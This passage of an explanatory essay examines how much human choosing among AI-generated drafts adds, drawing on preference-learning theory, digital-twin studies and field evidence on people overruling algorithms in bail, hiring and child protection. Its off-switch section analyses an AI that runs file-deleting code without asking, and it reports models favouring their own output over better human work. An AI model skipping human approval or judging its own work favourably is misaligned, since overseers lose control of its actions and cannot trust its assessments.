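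Four raters scored each story from 1 to 7. Stories from the confirm-only group scored 0.34 points lower than those from students who had supplied the outline, and 0.32 lower than those from students who worked with the AI throughout. The three arrangements saved similar amounts of time. The better writers lost the most from confirming only. In that group, the quality of a student's writing on the first day no longer made a detectable difference to the second story.

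The confirm-only stories were also more alike. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.779, compared with 0.710 when students supplied the outlines and 0.647 when students wrote without AI.

The study shows that students added more by contributing their own idea than by being able to reject the AI's. It doesn't show that confirming is useless, because it had no group of stories from the AI alone for comparison. It also didn't test choosing among several finished drafts, as the manager does.

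### Writers who have studied the editor

Writers who want to get into a magazine read its back issues. Approval training takes this kind of tailoring much further, and developers now aim for expert standards as well as general popularity. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reported that Anthropic described its Opus 4.7 model as "more tasteful", and that a spokesperson said its work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great.

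This reduces σ, the spread of unpredicted value. If the approval score accounts for three quarters of the variation in what an editor values, the spread of the remainder is half the original, and the gain from choosing among four drafts with equal scores falls from 0.62 to 0.31. If the score accounts for 96% of the variation, the gain is 0.12. These gains depend on the editor judging the remainder as accurately as before, so they are probably too high, because training tends to remove the obvious faults first.

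Training a model for approval reduces the oversight an editor's choice adds, but less so if the training used other people's standards. An approval score based on thousands of annotators may reflect the average reader's taste well but miss what distinguishes one magazine from another. The magazine's own acceptance records would capture more of that, though not the editor's reason for refusing a third divorce story this month.

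### Could another model be the editor?

Even if the drafts differ in ways that matter, a second AI model might choose among them as well as a person could, and the results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by one of the company's models. Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. So the researchers saw differences between AI-written proposals that the model largely missed.

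The gap could be smaller in ordinary use. The benchmark's designers looked for pairs on which people agreed, which favours the human figure. A commenter on *TASTE*, the post that introduced the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and said the model had used little computation. The commenter doubted that either had enough time to form a considered opinion.

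*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Like TASTE, this comparison measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

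*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided that problem by scoring results. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one high-end chip. If an expert needed 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient.

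The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much computation they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

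TasteVal is the best evidence against the idea that expert judgement is out of reach for machines. It applies most directly to work that gives quick, measurable feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn built into their tasks. A magazine editor doesn't get a score an hour after choosing a story. The experts also designed experiments and interpreted results without AI help, so the study doesn't show whether an expert choosing among the model's proposed experiments would beat the model alone.

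The research group Epoch AI got less favourable results when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, the two leading models averaged 65% on its grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

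That preference is a reason not to let a proposer judge its own drafts against a person's. It matters less when every draft comes from the same model. A different model might not share it.

If a model does the selecting, how much a person can still add depends on how accurate the model is and whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose there are four independent drafts with tied approval scores, σ = 1, and a person with an accuracy of 0.6. The last column gives the gain when the two judgements are combined in the best way:

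| Selecting model's accuracy | Correlation between its errors and the person's | Gain from the model alone | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

As with the shortlists of two, a person who is only as accurate as the model still helps if their errors are independent of the model's. The benefit almost disappears if both learned their taste from the same sources, or if the model is much more accurate than the person. In the second case, a person who ignored the model's choice and picked alone would reduce the gain from 0.93 to 0.62.

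## Knowledge the chooser has and the proposer lacks

The more accurate a selecting model is, the less a person can add to its choices. But a model can judge only by the information it receives, and the manager of the furniture shop may have facts it was not given. Those facts can make the manager's live choice valuable, even if the manager has no better taste than the proposer, because they change which option is best.

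Private knowledge comes in three kinds. The first is facts that nobody recorded. For example, the customer mentioned on the phone that she had already bought another table. The proposer can learn this only if the manager passes it on.

The chooser may have records that the proposer doesn't receive. For example, the chooser can see in a shop's order system that a customer's last two orders also arrived broken, while the proposer sees only today's complaint. Connecting the proposer to the order system would give it the same information.

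Other facts come to mind only when the person sees an option. One draft offers to collect the cracked table on Friday, and the manager remembers that the lift in the customer's building is out of order until Monday. The manager already knew this but wouldn't have thought to mention it, because it didn't matter until somebody proposed a Friday collection.

### Hayek's shipper and Meehl's broken leg

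The economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central planning on this sort of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Experts may be able to gather scientific knowledge in one place, but not knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. Hayek's examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about temporary opportunities. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that no one else has, but it is useful only if they make, or actively take part in, the decisions that depend on it.

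Hayek argued that such knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics. Compiling statistics requires lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Approval data has a similar weakness, because a comparison between two replies records which one won but usually not the circumstances that made it better for that customer.

Hayek's argument is weaker against a language model than against a planner in 1945, because a model can read ordinary messages without first turning them into statistics. The argument still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down. Hayek also thought that the "man on the spot" needs outside information, which he gets from prices in a market. An approval score could similarly help the manager by condensing the tastes of thousands of people into a number to weigh against local facts.

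The psychologist Paul Meehl described a related case in the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a certain professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare.

The example stands out because Meehl generally favoured formulas, which often predict better than experts do. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) ask why people still make most high-stakes predictions. One explanation they give is that people often have information missing from the algorithm's data.

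### A worse predictor who still adds information

A person can predict worse than a machine overall and still have information that no algorithm could extract from the machine's inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, constructed a small example. An outcome is the sum of three numbers:

- a recorded factor, equally likely to be anything from −2 to 2
- a private factor, equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1
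- random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The machine receives only the recorded factor and uses it as its prediction, which is the best it can do. The person sees both factors but scores each only as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The person's forecast is the sum of these two scores plus their own random error, also with a standard deviation of 1.

| Prediction | Average squared error |
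|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.67 |
| Person alone, after the best rescaling | 1.92 |
| Machine alone | 1.33 |
| Machine, adjusted using the person's forecast | 1.21 |
| Machine, if told the private factor exactly | 1.00 |

The first three figures come from Alur and colleagues, and the last two follow from their set-up. The adjustment subtracts the part of the person's forecast that the recorded factor explains, then adds a quarter of the remainder to the machine's prediction. A better algorithm couldn't get the error below 1.33 using the recorded factor alone, but this person's poor forecasts remove over a third of the error the private factor causes.

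However, a person who overruled the machine every time would double the error. Private knowledge improves the outcome only if the person gives it the right weight, and field evidence on overrides shows people often find this hard.

In the same paper, Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 real patients who came to emergency rooms with acute bleeding in the gut. Doctors can use a standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin, to help decide whom to admit. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, but it would have missed about 2% of those who needed admission, while the doctors missed 1%.

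But when patients had identical values for all nine facts, the doctors could still tell them apart better than chance. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's record may not mention this either, but a doctor can ask. No algorithm that uses only the nine facts can reproduce what the doctors added, although one that also included blood thinners might reproduce some of it.

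It is harder to find out which patients benefit from a doctor's judgement. In the 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical values, most containing only a handful of patients. They made progress by merging patients whom simple algorithms couldn't usefully distinguish, which left seven groups. Until someone does this kind of work, a designer may know that people have useful private knowledge without knowing which decisions to send them.

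In some tasks the relevant cases are easier to identify. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that algorithms beat doctors on average at reading chest X-rays, but that the doctors' judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. Their method could identify these patients in advance. This is weaker evidence for private knowledge, because the method doesn't show whether the doctors had extra information or had only noticed something in the X-rays that the models hadn't learned to use.

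### Why approval training averages over hidden circumstances

Approval training has a problem with anything that affects people's feedback but isn't part of the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which makes things slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

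The paper proves that in such cases, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options, standard preference learning ranks each option by its average chance of being preferred to the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which takes account of how often an option wins but not how strongly people prefer it.

The favourite under this rule may suit nobody. Suppose half of the shop's customers with cracked tables still need a table, and the other half have already bought one elsewhere. Their complaints read the same. The shop trains its reward model on the customers' own preferences among four replies:

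| Reply offers | Worth to customers who need a table | Worth to customers who have bought one | Average chance of beating another reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Full refund | 0 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Store credit | 4 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Smaller store credit | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |

Store credit is nobody's first choice, but it gets the highest approval score because everyone prefers it to the smaller credit, and when it is compared with any one of the other replies, half of the customers prefer it. Sending it to everyone is worth 4 per customer, while sending everyone a replacement would be worth 5 on average. A manager who knows which customers have already bought a table can achieve an average of 10.

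The replacement and the refund have the same approval score, but for any particular customer one is worth 10 and the other nothing. The choice between them therefore matters, contrary to the redundancy argument. The manager's knowledge is of little use if the menu consists of four polite letters offering store credit, since the manager would then have to reject them all and write a different one.

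Averaging isn't always this harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking normally agrees with the ranking by average worth if hidden circumstances affect every option independently and in the same random way. But they show that no method can recover average worth from comparisons alone in every case, even with unlimited data.

One proposal is to train the reward model to give each option a range of scores instead of a single one. A test of this used data in which annotators had judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version of the model attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the visible text when trained on both kinds of data together, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The method can therefore detect that the scores depend on something missing from the text without identifying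 what it is.

A shop could use such a model to decide which replies to show the manager. Siththaranjan and colleagues used theirs to make the system more cautious, by rating each option near the bottom of its range. With this change, the reward model preferred harmful answers to trick questions 13% of the time, down from 25%. In the furniture shop, the same method would again favour store credit, because no customer values it at less than 4.

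### Why not just tell the proposer?

The manager could type "she has already bought another table", and the proposer would draft a refund letter. In 2026 the manager may not need to type it, because AI assistants can read mail, files and past chats. If the customer mentioned her new table in an email, an assistant connected to the shop's inbox can find it. If the proposer receives every relevant fact the manager has, the manager has no private knowledge to contribute.

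This objection is largely right about unshared records, but unrecorded facts are different because someone has to make the effort to describe them. In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) model a shopper who can describe what they want, inspect several options, or do some of both, with each taking effort.

In the model, a product has d features, such as colour and size, and so does the shopper's taste. A product that suits the shopper perfectly is worth 1, and one unrelated to their taste is worth 0. Every product is somebody's favourite, so no product is better overall, much as no draft is better overall when approval scores tie. The interaction has three steps:

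1. The shopper sends a description, which can be vague or precise. Its cost is proportional to the information it conveys.
2. The assistant updates its estimate of the shopper's taste and offers a menu of n products.
3. The shopper picks the best one. The cost of inspecting the menu is proportional to the logarithm of n, so going from one option to two costs as much as going from eight to sixteen.

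The best policy depends partly on how the assistant chooses the products. Suppose it draws them at random according to its beliefs about the shopper's taste, which Dong and colleagues consider the default for generative AI. A mix of describing and browsing is then best when both take moderate effort. The shopper describes some features, and the menu covers the possibilities for the rest. Dong and colleagues give online shopping for electronics or clothes as an example.

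If describing their taste takes too much effort compared with inspecting options, the shopper should say nothing and only look. Window shopping is an example, since people may not know what they want until they see it. If describing takes very little effort, the shopper should describe their taste carefully and receive one option, because inspecting a second isn't worth the effort. A person who commissions a long research report is in this position, since few people want to read five versions of it.

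With 15 features and costs that Dong and colleagues consider plausible, the best menu has 15 options. Their formula for menu size is e^(αd), where d is the number of features and α depends on the costs. They give α as 0.15 for this case, but that would produce only nine options, and 15 options would require about 0.18. At that value, a decision with 30 features would need over 200 options. Description helps avoid such long menus. Without any description, the best of 15 random products with 15 features would be worth only about 0.45 to the shopper.

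A more sophisticated assistant can lean further towards the description than its beliefs alone would suggest. With many features, a mix is then no longer best, and the shopper should use only the cheaper of the two activities. The value of the chosen product is approximately

√(1 − e^(−2I/d)),

where I is the information from the description plus the logarithm of n. For example, 0.2 nats of information per feature produces a value of about 0.57, whether it comes from describing, choosing or both. One more bit of description is worth the same as doubling the menu, so there is no reason to pay for the more expensive one.

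The model therefore supports part of the objection. Access to mail and files reduces the effort of describing the situation, so the chooser should need fewer options, and for some decisions a single proposal is enough. But the shop manager couldn't have described the problem with the lift with any reasonable amount of effort, because it came to mind only when a draft mentioned Friday. Seeing options is an easier way to bring facts like that into the decision.

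The model overstates the value of long menus because it assumes that the shopper always recognises the best option and that the effort of inspection rises slowly with the number of options. Reading eight letters takes about eight times as long as reading one, so the manager's best menu is probably shorter than the model implies.

### How well models predict individuals

An assistant that has read someone's files may still be unable to predict what that person would choose. Researchers test this with digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

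*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Each digital twin, an AI simulation of one person, had that person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins captured which people would give higher answers than others.

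| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy came almost entirely from general patterns in how people answer. Hundreds of a person's own answers raised it by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and the difference from a model given only demographics could be due to chance. The personal data improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

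Other studies report better results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data behind these twins, found an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predict their later ones. People's inconsistency limits any model's accuracy, so some of the variation the twins missed was not stable preference.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. One likely reason the correlation was higher than Peng and colleagues' is that the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, while Peng and colleagues ran new studies. More data improved the twins, but with diminishing returns.

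Suppose a proposer could predict a manager's preferences among drafts as well as these twins predicted survey answers. A correlation of 0.59 would reduce the spread of unpredicted value by about a fifth, so the gain from choosing among four independent drafts would fall from 0.62 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.2 would barely reduce the gain.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also summarise a study by Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Measured against how consistent the people themselves were, the twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions instead of describing their attitudes. The game score is probably the better guide to how well a model would predict a choice.

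*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, a November 2026 paper on personality questionnaires, reached a conclusion similar to that of Peng and colleagues. It found that many models had low average errors because they stayed close to typical answers, and that only a few combinations of model and personality trait showed clear signs of predicting individuals. Stronger models may do better. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested only models with openly available weights, and the main results in *Twin-2K-500* come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

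### When an AI should defer to a better-informed person

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each see something the other may not. As before, the AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision. Both want the same outcome, asking carries no penalty, and the human is rational.

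If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without making the outcome worse. It never needs to defer if it knows everything the human does. However, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information leads the AI to defer less.

In one of them, an AI has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. The code is of type A or type B, which only the AI can see. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, which the AI can't see. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

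| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. In the first case, the person can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. The best plan is then for the AI always to ask and for the person to approve only if the number starts with 2, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Now suppose the person can see the full version number. If the AI still always asks, the person should approve on versions 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average payoff to 7/6. But the average can reach 4/3 if the AI runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is type B, so they can refuse it on version 1.0 and avoid the loss of 5. The person makes fewer decisions despite having more information, and in one case in six the AI runs type A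 code on version 1.1 and loses 2.

The extra information improves the outcome while reducing the person's authority over it. A designer who wants the AI always to ask would have to accept an average payoff of 7/6 instead of 4/3, unless the AI can show the person the type of code. In that case, the person can make every decision and the average payoff rises to 5/3. But partial communication doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the AI one extra message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

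The payoff is 5/3 whether the AI shares all its information with the person or the person tells the AI the full version number and the AI decides alone. The outcome is the same, but the person still makes the decision only in the first case.

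## How well people use private knowledge when they may overrule a machine

Someone who overrules an AI system because of a fact it lacks may give that fact too much or too little weight. Studies of courts and hiring suggest that people often misjudge the weight, while a trial in child protection had better results.

### How a real clue can make a decision worse

Suppose the furniture shop's AI system gives a refund letter an 80% chance of being the right reply to a complaint and a replacement letter 20%. The manager remembers that the customer sounded fond of the table on the phone. Customers who want a replacement sound like this twice as often as customers who want a refund, so the call is evidence for a replacement. It lowers the odds in favour of the refund from 4:1 to 2:1, which still leaves the refund with a 67% chance of being right. If the manager overrules the system because of the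 call, the chance of sending the right letter falls to 33%.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. The system predicts that a replacement table will arrive in ten days, and the manager hears that a driver is ill, which delays deliveries by two days on average. The manager should add two days. If we measure errors by their squares, adding four is as bad on average as adding none, and adding five is worse. An adjustment helps only when it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the right size.

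People can also count the same information twice. If the customer wrote her email in capital letters, the system has already taken her anger into account. A manager who then hears her shouting on the phone learns little, but may treat the call as a separate reason to change the reply. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and include it in a model of when AI assistance makes people's decisions worse.

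Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

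### A risk score that left out the new allegation

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomized field experiment in a large Colorado county. The county's child protection agency receives reports of suspected abuse and neglect, and each weekday morning teams of about five social workers choose about 30% of the reported families to investigate.

The agency gave the teams an algorithm that estimates a child's chance of entering foster care within two years. It shows the result as a score from 1 to 20, where 1 means a chance below 0.5% and 20 means 48%. The score depends mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. It doesn't use the new allegation, partly because the state's servers don't hold the text of new reports and partly because the agency chose to keep some information for the workers.

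Before the trial, the workers trained on examples in which the score and the allegation supported different decisions. For example, a child with no history might have a low score, but state law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history might have a high score, but the agency shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't legally amount to abuse or neglect.

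From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly divided households into two groups. The teams could see the scores for only one group. In both groups, the workers could look up nearly all the same history themselves, and they were free to ignore any score they saw. The researchers followed the 4,681 children in the trial through hospital records.

Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.07). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

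The teams achieved this by making better choices among children with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whom the teams didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score, compared with 0.1 when it had (p = 0.07 for the difference). Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

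Grimon and Mills think that the score changed what the workers paid attention to. Because it summarized the family's history, the team could spend more effort on what the new allegation meant given that history. When the score was visible, the meeting notes were 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5% more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The workers may also have considered whether a visit would help, which a prediction of risk doesn't show. For example, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

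The experiment is good evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that workers with the score decided better than the algorithm would have alone. It randomized access to the algorithm, and people made the decisions in both groups. The law ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers who saw the score did slightly better than this rule, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial also didn't test a score that included the new allegation, so it can't show whether leaving the allegation out was wise.

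### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did much worse. They decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overruled 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

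The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The algorithm's results are hard to calculate because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release nearly everyone. The researchers could therefore use the trend across judges to estimate how much misconduct would occur if every defendant below a given score went free.

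They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the judges had followed the algorithm's ranking. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Overall, 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. So the people the judges detained were probably less risky, on average, than the people they released.

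The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This wasn't only luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

The better and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues trained new algorithms to imitate each group's decisions, using only the information the original algorithm had. The two imitations performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their imitation while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from how the judges used information the algorithm lacked.

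Most of that information came from a written report, because the judges usually decided before the hearing. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

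Recent events affected the weaker judges too. After they heard the case of a defendant who was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. But the estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the researchers counted judges as better unless there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm. The better group beat the algorithm by 1.5 points on average, but some of its members probably didn't. The evidence about what good judges do differently is therefore less certain than the evidence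 that most judges do badly.

### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar problem at 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs. Turnover in these jobs is high, and half the workers who leave do so within about three months. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the workers they hired afterwards stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still hire whomever they wanted.

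The study counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. It divided that count by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. For example, suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, green being the higher rating, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate was 22%.

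A manager who knows something useful about an applicant will make exceptions, but so will a manager who is biased or overconfident. If useful knowledge were the main reason for exceptions, managers who made more of them should have hired better workers. But among the 445 managers in the study, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

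Some managers might have made more exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and the yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. Managers also didn't seem to be choosing faster workers at the expense of length of employment. Where the firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably more productive workers.

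The researchers couldn't see job offers, so they would wrongly count a hire as an exception if a manager chose a yellow applicant only after every green had declined. But the result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. They also didn't randomize how much freedom managers had, and they warn that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled work.

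### The same weight every time

The judges and managers may have overruled the machine for bad reasons, but people can also make too little use of good reasons. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe a habit that would produce both mistakes, which they call naive advice weighting. A person averages their own forecast with the algorithm's and always gives their own the same weight, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

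Suppose a shop manager always averages their own sales forecast with an algorithm's. For an ordinary table, the algorithm correctly forecasts 100 sales and the manager guesses 120, so the average of 110 is 10 too high. For another table, the manager correctly expects 140 sales because they know about a television advert that isn't in the algorithm's data. The algorithm again forecasts 100, so the average of 120 is 20 too low. The manager should have used the algorithm's forecast for the first table and their own for the second.

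Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this by asking people to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using a fixed weight, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's forecast only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%.

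Reminding people which facts a model lacks doesn't always help, however. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023), 664 people estimated house prices with the help of a model. They saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. One group got no reminder that the model lacked these facts, a second got one at the start, and a third got one at the start and another with every house.

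All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,800 per house. Neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy overall, and the single reminder made less experienced participants slightly less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to correct its estimates. The repeated reminders did, however, make experienced participants more likely to combine the model's estimate with the three missing facts. Otherwise, they tended to rely on their own assessment of the house.

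The reminders may have added little. Everyone had only eight facts to read and saw the true price after guessing on each of 12 practice houses, so participants without reminders also learned to use the bathrooms and the rating. The type of heating predicted prices well on its own but added almost nothing to what the model could infer from other facts. Participants could have counted it twice, but they seem to have learned from the practice houses to ignore it.

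### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Knowing what the machine leaves out seems to help, but it isn't enough. The Colorado workers knew that the score summarised history and that the new allegation was theirs to assess. In contrast, Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which child abuse hotline screeners said they were unsure what information their algorithm had. The bail judges had a full list of the facts behind the risk scores, yet most of them still did badly.

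The quality of the remaining information probably matters more. A new allegation of abuse bears directly on whether a child is in danger, while a missing telephone number is weak evidence of whether a defendant will commit a crime. The better judges seem to have focused on the facts that mattered. This suggests that a designer should identify useful information that only the person has before letting that person overrule the machine.

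Feedback is a plausible third factor, but these studies provide less evidence for it. The hiring managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they may not have known how their exceptions turned out. When police rearrested a released defendant, the new case usually went to a different judge. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who later committed misconduct, but they didn't test this. The people estimating house prices did learn from feedback. In Colorado, the score's benefit didn't grow during the trial, so learning probably doesn't explain it.

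The Colorado trial also differed from the courts in other ways that may have mattered. The workers had to decide unanimously as a team, and the algorithm gave them a risk level without recommending what to do.

Another approach is to limit when people can overrule the machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave uncertain cases to people, who would also see its prediction. This policy would work if the AI's confidence reflected everything relevant, but it could fail in cases like Meehl's broken leg, where the machine is confident because it lacks the decisive fact.

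### What carries over to AI trained for approval

The algorithms in these studies predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date or how long a worker will stay. They were mostly not trained to produce what people approve of. The child protection score comes closest, because it predicts foster care placements, which depend partly on officials' judgement.

People will probably make the same mistakes when choosing among AI proposals, since the mistakes concern how people treat their own knowledge. A shop manager who has just dealt with a fraudulent complaint may become too suspicious of the next few customers, much as the weaker judges became harsher after hearing about a violent crime.

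Those mistakes will often do less harm when the options are tied. A judge who overrules a good risk score for an irrelevant reason loses the information in the score, but a manager who chooses among four drafts with the same approval score for an irrelevant reason does no worse on average than someone picking at random. Weak clues are also more useful in a tie. If the refund and replacement letters had started out equally likely to be right, the customer's fondness for the table would have raised the replacement's chance to two in three, and the manager would have been correct to act on it.

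But a manager can do worse than choosing at random by consistently misreading clues, as most of the judges seem to have done. The manager's accuracy, ρ, is then negative in the earlier formula for the gain from choosing. With an accuracy of −0.1 and four independent drafts, the manager loses about 0.1σ per choice, or £5 per complaint if σ is £50.

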